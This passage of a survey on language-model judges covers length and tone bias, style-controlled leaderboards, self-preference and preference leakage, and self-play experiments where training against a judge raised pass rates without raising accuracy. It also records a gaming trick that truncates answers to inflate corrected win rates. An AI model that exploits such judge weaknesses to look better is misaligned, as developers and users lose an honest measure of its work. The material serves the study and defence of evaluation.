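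Their experiment with altered answers is better evidence. They took the answers of their top-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, altered them in several ways, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

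The model that rewrote the answers had instructions not to change or remove any factual claims. Comparing sarcasm with factual errors isn't quite fair, since a wrong fact may take up one sentence of a long answer while sarcasm runs through all of it. But for most purposes an irritating answer with the right facts is more useful than a polite one with an important fact wrong, and the judge's scores favored the polite one.

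Feuer and colleagues also compared benchmarks using eight leading models. Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's ratings from human votes, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. Eight models are too few for precise figures, and the 0.51 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

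Their training results are consistent with this. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, one Llama model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8. Its average rose from 43.9 to 48.9 on safety tests and from 36.6 to 38.5 on instruction-following tests, but fell from 23.6 to 21.8 on world-knowledge tests. The training helped, but much less than the Arena-Hard score suggests.

Tone still affects current judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Emotional tone affected the 2026 judges at least as strongly as the older ones. Across the padding and tone tests combined, the accuracy of the five 2026 judges fell from 94–98 per cent to 77–84 per cent. Like padding, an emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear, so tone alone may not explain the whole drop.

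### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval's developers at first did not correct for length, because people had shown a preference for longer answers similar to the judge model's. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, the judge's preference proved far more exploitable than people's probably is. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length.

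They start by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 per cent. The model term is the model's general advantage over the comparison model. The instruction term allows for some prompts being harder than others for the comparison model. The length term is

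φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

where φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for that model. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so an enormous difference in length counts for only a little more than a large one.

The next step is to set the length term to zero for every prompt and average the predicted probabilities. Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer to one prompt is one standard deviation longer. If we ignore the instruction term, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the model's predicted chance of winning is 55 per cent. Setting the length term to zero lowers that chance to 40 per cent.

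To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The columns show win rates in per cent against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
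| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points before the correction and by about 10 afterwards. The correction worked even better for Mixtral. For the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from about 14 or 15 points to 12, although their corrected scores were higher, so the gap shrank more in relative terms. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, because a very short answer can leave out things the user needed.

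Models that write short answers rose in the corrected ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places, while several open models with much longer answers lost eight. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the improvement could be due to chance. Arena's voters also tended to prefer longer answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that the corrected score measures correctness better.

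The correction made a new kind of cheating possible. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the comparison model's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, so an uncorrected win rate of 3.7 per cent became a corrected rate of 25.9 per cent. Adding a penalty for large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

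A simpler check is to compare only answers of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this in an evaluation of medical models, but when it compared its fine-tuned models with the originals, only 6 to 50 questions per model had answers close enough in length. Matching discards a lot of data if one model almost always writes more, which is when a correction matters most.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

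In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its match-ups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused somewhat too many requests.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators then corrected the ratings for style. They added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For models A and B with strengths s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub>,

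P(A beats B) = logistic(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + γ<sub>3</sub>z<sub>3</sub> + γ<sub>4</sub>z<sub>4</sub>)

Each z is the difference between the two answers' values on one feature, divided by the sum of those values and then rescaled. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The fit estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients γ together from all the votes. The corrected leaderboard ranks models by strength alone, which is the same as assuming that their answers don't differ in style.

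Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 per cent. The top models were close enough together that adjusting for style changed their ranks. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eleventh, Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to eighteenth, and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

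LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be correct, so correcting for length may also remove credit for the reasoning.

### Whether style belongs to quality

People want answers that are easy to read, so a correction that removes every effect of style can remove something they value. If a chatbot is too terse, the corrected win rate also estimates how well it would do with answers of normal length, which its users don't get.

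Whether to correct a score should therefore depend on what it is meant to measure. If it is meant to show which chatbot users prefer, the judge should favour formatting as much as users do, and only the excess should be removed. In Soumik's small sample, that excess would be the difference between 57 per cent for people and up to 97 per cent for a judge. If the score is meant to show which chatbot is right more often, formatting should not raise it, even if every user likes formatting. Arena's raw ratings come from users' votes, so they already measure preference, and correcting them makes sense only to answer a different question.

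It isn't clear that correcting for style makes a ranking a better measure of ability. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, the French government's equivalent of Arena. They compared the rankings before and after correction with seven measures that don't use votes. The uncorrected ranking correlated at 0.72 with one of these, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after also correcting for length and language. On all seven measures, the ranking corrected for formatting matched slightly less well than the uncorrected one, though none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance.

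On Compar:IA, a model's average use of bold text, lists and headings had a correlation of 0.60 with its rating. Formatting may win votes, or models that give better answers may also format them more, and votes alone can't distinguish these explanations. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings both with and without a correction for style. A model that does well on both is a safer choice than one whose position depends on the correction. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 went from 47th to first when style control was switched on, and Mistral Medium went from second to 28th.

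### Correcting one feature leaves the others

A regression can correct only for the features it includes. Setting the length term to zero leaves the effects of formatting and tone in the score, so a developer can still use them to raise it. On Chatbot Arena, correcting for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eighth, and it fell to eleventh when LMSYS also corrected for markdown.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* observes that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and adds an answer's emoji count and emotional tone to the controls. Neither version of the controls included variety of vocabulary. In the French study, an increase of one standard deviation in that variety went with 17 per cent higher odds of winning, compared with 11 per cent for bold text and 8 per cent for length. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places when Zilinskas and colleagues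 corrected for formatting, and 48 places when they also corrected for length and language.

Features that usually occur together are hard to correct for separately. In LMSYS's analysis, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression included length, because answers with lists tend to be long. The right correction for lists therefore depends on what else is in the regression, and it may change if developers start adding lists to short answers.

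Confidence is even harder to correct for, because it is partly content. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models graded answers to interview questions and gave confident answers an average of 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review scientific papers rewritten in different styles. Confident or hesitant wording had a large effect on its ratings, while native or non-native English had no clear effect. But "this treatment works" and "this treatment may work" are different claims, and the evidence determines which deserves the higher mark. A correction that removed all credit for confidence would penalise justified claims as much as unjustified ones.

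## Judges that favour their own and related models

An imitation model picks up its teacher's style of writing as well as general habits such as long answers and headings. If the teacher or another model from the same company is the judge, as GPT-4 was for Vicuna, it may give the imitation model higher scores for writing like its teacher.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. A judge that prefers its own answer because it is better isn't showing this bias. For example, a judge that answers £100 to the jacket question is right to prefer this to a rival's £96, and a strong model ought to choose its own answers over a weak model's most of the time. Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on data from itself or from a related model, such as another version from the same company.

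In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared judges' win rates for six models with the win rates from human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 per cent higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 per cent higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and there was too little data to tell whether self-preference was the cause. The researchers saw no easy way to run a controlled test, which would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

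### Do judges recognise their own writing?

For *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5 per cent accuracy.

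The design includes a check for bias that doesn't need human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both judge the same pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair from each model. If neither is biased, GPT-4's average confidence in its own summaries and GPT-3.5's in its own should add up to 1. The sum was above 1 for every pair of models tested this way, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries.

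Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both models reached over 90 per cent accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries rose linearly with recognition accuracy. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, followed the same linear relationship. The researchers don't treat this as proof that recognition causes self-preference. A model trained to pick its own summary when asked which one it wrote might also pick it when asked which is better.

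### Separating bias from merit

The obvious measure of a judge's bias, which compares its ratings of its own family with its ratings of other families, can be misleading, as Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters*. In their study, judges from four families of open models compared answers from the same four families, though no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judges looked strongly biased because they gave Qwen's answers 62.0 per cent of the available support and the other families' answers 46.0 per cent on average. The Yi judges looked fair, giving Yi's answers 49.7 per cent and the others 50.1.

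But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst. The other families' judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4 per cent and Yi's 42.1. The Qwen and Yi judges each scored their own family 7.6 points above those figures. Across the four families, judges' bias towards their own family ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* measures how much individual models favour their own answers. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written which. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Qwen ranked its own answers above only 18.8 per cent of its competitors'.

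Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 per cent of their competitors, but the other judges also placed them about second on average. Its bias of 0.97 places was almost as large as possible, because an answer in second place can rise only one place. This limit makes its bias hard to compare with that of Sol, whose answers the other judges ranked between fourth and fifth. The other judges aren't necessarily right, since a model may write answers in a certain way because that way is better, and then correctly reward it. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judges were right.

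Human votes are an independent but noisy standard. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters 94.5 per cent of the time when the voters preferred GPT-4's answer, and 42.5 per cent when they preferred its rival's. The paper used the difference, 0.52, as the measure of GPT-4's self-preference, which was the highest of the eight judges.

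Even a perfect judge could score almost as high on this measure. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people vote for the better answer nine times out of ten. They will then vote for GPT-4 82 times, 81 of them correctly, and for its rival 18 times, nine of them correctly. A judge that always chose the better answer would agree with 99 per cent of the votes for GPT-4 and 50 per cent of the votes for its rival, a difference of 0.49 with no bias.

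Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression instead. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from a relative)

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ is its preference for its own answers, and λ is its preference for answers from other models in its family. If the constant is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the model that wrote it and 0.40 from an unrelated judge. The regression also allows for some judges being more generous than others.

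One study fitted a regression to nine models' ratings of their own and each other's answers to 596 prompts, with three trained people also rating every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both themselves and their relatives, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The effects were often only around 0.02, but average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1, so an effect that small could change the order of two leading models. If the human ratings miss some real differences in quality, the regression may count those differences as self-preference.

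### The judge's own mistakes

Answer keys avoid the noise in human ratings. On tasks with known answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but that much of this preference was deserved. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted, especially on questions the judge had trouble answering.

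A judge that favours its own wrong answer to a question may simply be guessing. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, it is judging the question poorly rather than favouring itself. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

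Results varied widely between models. On maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 32.9 per cent support and other models' wrong answers 37.6 per cent, so it had no self-preference. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4 per cent support and other models' 42.1 per cent. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the summary experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than other models', though GPT-5, not people, decided which summaries were inferior.

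This control may also remove some real bias. If the other models write much like the judge, a preference for familiar writing would raise the judge's support for their wrong answers too, and the subtraction would hide that preference.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even when judges only had to say whether a program would pass a given test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to accept its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. These errors were rare, as 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct. GPT-5 may have missed bugs in its own code for the same reason it wrote them. When judges checked whether responses followed simple instructions, such as "no commas", the bias was much smaller and statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges.

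Some experiments show no self-preference after such corrections. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the positive self-preference effects disappeared when the researchers excluded two of the ten judges, which were poor at telling good work from bad. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between its scores for its own work and for others' work, but nearly every other judge also rated its work highly.

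### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a judge's bias extends to models trained on its outputs. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of two base models without chat training, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

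On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1 per cent against Gemini's student. Gemini, judging the same answers, gave GPT-4o's student 36.8 per cent, so each judge ranked its own student first. To calculate a leakage score, the researchers subtract each student's average win rate across the two judges from its win rate under its own teacher, divide the result by that average, and then take the mean for the two students. Here the values are 9.15/45.95 for GPT-4o's student and 9.15/54.05 for Gemini's, which give a score of 18.4 per cent. When the students are about evenly matched, the score is roughly the number of percentage points by which the judges' win rates differ.

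The next table shows how the score, averaged over the two benchmarks, depends on the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. All the students are Mistral models, and the judges are from the GPT and Gemini families.

| Writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
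| A model fine-tuned on the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative | 2.8% |

Leakage thus persisted almost undiminished through an extra generation of training. It grew with the share of the judge's text in the training data, with no safe threshold. It was much weaker, at 5.2 per cent, when the students learned from the teacher's verdicts on other models' answers instead of copying its text.

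The leakage score measures disagreement between two judges. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had scores close to zero when paired with each other, which could mean that neither favoured its own student or that they shared the same preferences. A high score doesn't show which judge is biased. When three people compared answers to 100 of the questions, their votes suggested that Gemini was the most biased towards its students and Llama the least.

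### How leakage can reorder a ranking

Suppose two models each answer 500 prompts, and a judge compares their answers with a third model's. The stronger model beats the third model on 225 prompts (45 per cent), and the weaker one does so on 200 (40 per cent). The weaker model was trained on the judge's outputs, and the judge wrongly gives it 30 of the 300 comparisons it should lose. If the judge makes no other mistakes, the weaker model gets 230 wins (46 per cent) and ranks above the stronger one.

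More generally, if a model deserves a win rate of w and the judge wrongly awards it a fraction f of its losses, then

judged win rate = w + f × (1 − w)

The model overtakes a rival with a win rate of v when f is more than (v − w)/(1 − w), which is 8.3 per cent in this example. It takes less leakage when the two models' win rates are closer. A developer could cause this unintentionally by using the most popular strong model both to write training data and to check progress.

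Leakage may have helped Vicuna, but it can't easily explain why Vicuna got 92 per cent of ChatGPT's marks, because GPT-4 was also related to ChatGPT. It more plausibly explains Vicuna's near-tie with Google's Bard. Li and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2.0, with a GPT-4 judge, ranked three sizes of Vicuna an average of 1.33 places higher than Chatbot Arena's voters did. The difference is small and covers only three models, and GPT-4's other biases could account for it.

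### Recognition, familiarity and style

Judges can favour their own answers without being told who wrote them. In the medical study, showing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. But when Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as theirs on one of the two sets of articles, though not clearly on the other.

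Leakage is unlikely to come from judges recognising their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify those answers, the judges were right only 30 to 53 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. But a small classifier trained on the answers could tell, 82.4 per cent of the time, which of three students had written an answer, so the teachers had clearly influenced their students' writing.

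Another explanation is that judges favour text that is familiar to them. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues tested six open models and found that most favoured low-perplexity answers, often more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity, four of the six were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. The researchers couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, which had the strongest apparent bias, because its perplexities weren't available.

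Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave the tokens in a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave those in an unrelated model's. Adding these probabilities to their regression reduced the effect of model family by 61 per cent, and the remaining effect was still statistically significant. But a good answer may also be more predictable, so familiarity isn't necessarily why judges favour related models. A better test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

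In the closest experiment to such a test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5 per cent to 9.0 when the style was neutralised and to 9.8 when the formatting was. The reductions for Llama and Gemini were smaller. Style and formatting therefore seem to account for a good part of the leakage, though rewriting may also have changed the quality of the answers.

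### Using a judge from another family

The usual remedy is to choose a judge unrelated to the models being compared. This is sensible when there are only two or three models and their training data is known. In the leakage experiments, even switching from a closely related judge to a distantly related one cut the score by two-thirds.

Avoiding related judges is harder on a leaderboard, because almost any strong judge will be related to some of the entrants. Developers also rarely disclose which models wrote their training data, so a model from another company may still have been trained on the judge's output. The bias also extends to unrelated models that behave like the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between judges' scores and how similarly the judge and the graded model behave. Some of that correlation reflects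 ability, because strong models tend to give the same correct answers, but a relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

A judge unrelated to the models it grades can also be less accurate. In the audit of 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions with known answers. Replacing Gemini with Llama could easily do more harm than a family bias of 3 to 8 points.

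Combining judges from several model families avoids relying on one. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The benefit came mainly from including good judges and less from the variety of families.

Telling a judge to be impartial doesn't seem to work. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student more often than it wrongly preferred the rival, by 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a warning against favouritism. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts using its errors on similar comparisons reduced the difference to 7.3, but that requires human labels for some comparisons.

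## What happens when answers are optimised against a judge

A judge that can solve a problem may still grade an answer to it wrongly, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 maths test described earlier. Zheng and colleagues noticed that even when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, it often repeated the exact mistake in the chatbots' answers. This is called anchoring, where the answer in the prompt pulls the judge's own answer towards it.

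In a one-off comparison, anchoring makes a judge score answers too highly. It does more damage when a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, because the training then rewards the kinds of wrong answer the judge accepts.

### Self-play on school maths

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The model judged its own answers, a set-up known as self-play. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, then accepted or rejected each one without seeing the answer key. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. As a held-out check, a program compared the model's answers to 1,319 other problems with a key that neither the judge nor the training had used.

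During optimisation, the share of the model's answers that the judge passed rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, while the share that were correct fell slightly, from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent.

After the training, wrong answers were more likely to be accepted even when the original, untrained model judged them. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers from before the training and 89 per cent of those from after it. The training might also have made the model a more lenient judge, since it both wrote and judged the answers, but that can't explain an increase measured with the untrained model. Padding doesn't explain it either, because the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before.

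Zhou then repeated the training, using the answer key instead of the judge to assign rewards. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. The inflation therefore came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from the training method.

The low accuracy was artificial, because Zhou switched off the model's built-in reasoning and made it reply in a short fixed format so that a capable model would behave like a weak one. When the model could reason, it got 84 per cent of a related set of problems right, and the gap after training was only 9 points. Self-play doesn't always inflate the pass rate either. In three of five runs with Google's Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed the same. In the other two, the pass rate didn't rise.

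### Why weak models have the most room

The size of the gap follows from how often the model is right and how often the judge errs. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and *m* its false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). The answers that pass are the correct ones it doesn't reject and the wrong ones it accepts:

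pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting the accuracy leaves

gap = (1 − a)f − am

Before self-play, the accuracy was 0.209 and the false-positive rate 0.651. The judge accepted 96.4 per cent of correct answers, so the false-negative rate was 0.036. This gives

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507

which matches the measured gap of 0.716 − 0.209. So the judge was already overstating the model's success by 51 points before any training, and self-play added another 23.

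The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. This ceiling is higher for weaker models because they give more wrong answers that the judge could accept. Zhou's results show how close training can get to it.

| Model and test | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
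| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

The same arithmetic can narrow the gaps between chatbots in a ranking. Suppose that a strong chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 20 per cent, and that a judge accepts every correct answer and 65 per cent of wrong ones. Their pass rates are 93 and 72 per cent, so a 60-point difference in accuracy becomes a 21-point difference in pass rate. If the weak chatbot's developer trains it until the judge accepts 90 per cent of its wrong answers, its pass rate rises to 92 per cent, almost the same as the strong chatbot's. The strong chatbot's developer could do the same, but its pass rate would rise only to 98 per cent.

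### Other judges and panels

If self-play had found quirks specific to one judge, a second judge would catch the errors. Zhou had four other models grade the same answers, along with a panel that accepted an answer only if all three of its judges accepted it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
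| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge, including models that had played no part in the training, accepted more wrong answers after self-play than before. The figures come from the mildest of three training runs. Averaged over all three runs, the panel accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers after self-play.

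The panel's 55 per cent is barely lower than the 57 per cent for Llama alone, so the other two members contributed almost nothing. If the three had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 47 per cent. Zhou's explanation is that the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. As plausibility rises, each judge becomes more likely to accept, and so does a panel under any sensible voting rule. Switching from unanimity to a majority vote would only make the panel more lenient.

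Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41 to 73 per cent, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 per cent. A panel of this kind is a poor defence against answers optimised to pass it, though it may still be useful for grading other answers.

### Committing to an answer first

To counter anchoring, Zhou told the judge to work out the answer itself and to reject the model's answer if in doubt. The judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. Zhou then kept the model's answer in the prompt but required the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and to accept the model's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 per cent, or roughly one wrong answer accepted in the sample of 128 problems.

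This procedure is called commit-first judging. In the jacket example, the judge would have to write "£100" before comparing the answers, and then reject £96 no matter how friendly the explanation is.

A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate. Qwen3-4B got 93 per cent of these problems right when it solved them alone, which puts the limit at 7 per cent. The judge that had only been told to recompute accepted wrong answers at ten times that rate, so it can't have recomputed independently of the answer it was shown.

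Hiding the model's answer until the judge has finished works equally well. On the full set of 1,319 maths problems, this version accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers and 97 per cent of correct ones. When Zhou also used it to supply the training reward, it accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers checked over three runs. This stopped the scores from inflating, but the model's accuracy hardly changed.

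In the experiments with Gemma, some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than independence. The judge that solved the problem first had its reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write at most 256.

Commit-first judging also needs a judge that can do the task. Zhou showed this on 120 programming problems, using best-of-n selection without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the share the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. With the program the judge rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share passing the tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. Committing first made this judge slightly worse, widening the gap to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. For the larger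 Qwen3-8B, committing first cut the gap from 38 points to 23.

The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal on this task. Llama 3.1 8B understated the quality of the programs it chose by 11 points under a strict instruction, and overstated the quality of the same programs by 72 points under a lenient one.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tried the remedy with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for four small Python tasks, eight at a time. Half of each program's score came from passing tests, and half came from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the program through DeepEval, a widely used evaluation tool, with the recommended settings. The search kept the two best programs as the starting point for the next eight and stopped after 12 rounds and 96 programs. A second set of tests, hidden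 from the search, checked whether each program was correct. Gozel counted a program as wrongly praised if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed these hidden tests.

One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). Many of the programs also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which don't touch. Opus wrongly praised 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in another. When explaining one perfect score, it described exactly what the faulty line did and gave that as a reason for the mark. Wahi reports a similar case in which a code library silently discarded every error, and a judge called this defensive programming and gave the library 4 out of 5.

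The search kept flawed programs that were already present in the first round. In each run, the judge wrongly praised all but six programs at most, and the first round alone had eight, so at least two of those must have been flawed. Correct programs had no advantage because Sonnet and Opus misread the task in the same way and none of the visible tests covered the case.

Gozel then had Opus write its own program for each task before any judging, and compare the others with it. On the interval task, the number of wrongly praised programs fell to 0 of 96 in both runs. On the second task, reading written durations, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Opus's own program wrongly accepted badly formed durations, so programs with the same fault matched it. One run ended with programs that scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as Opus's, although their evaluation score was 0.99. The other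 run recovered to 0.958. With ordinary judging, both runs had ended with fully correct programs. Sonnet solved the remaining two tasks in the first round, so there was nothing left to exploit.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper judge, did better on the interval task, wrongly praising only 4 of 96 programs with the ordinary settings. To find out why, Gozel asked both judges to solve each task three times. Haiku solved the interval task all three times, while Opus solved it once. Neither solved the duration task. These checks cost about 3 pence for Haiku and 15 pence for Opus, and a developer could run them before deciding whether to trust a judge with a task.

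Opus's one success in three also suggests that the perfect result on the interval task was partly luck. The solution Opus had committed to was correct where Gozel recorded it. If Opus had committed to one of the wrong solutions, the search could have settled on that mistake, as it did with durations. The evidence is also thin because only two tasks showed any effect and Haiku's result comes from a single run. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the tasks, tests and run records for others to check.

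Gozel found that none of the 24 relevant default configurations in eight popular evaluation frameworks used commit-first judging. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the answer already in view, an approach that had failed in Zhou's tests. Gozel traced all nine to one prompt by a typing error that had been copied along with it.

### Does a stronger judge help?

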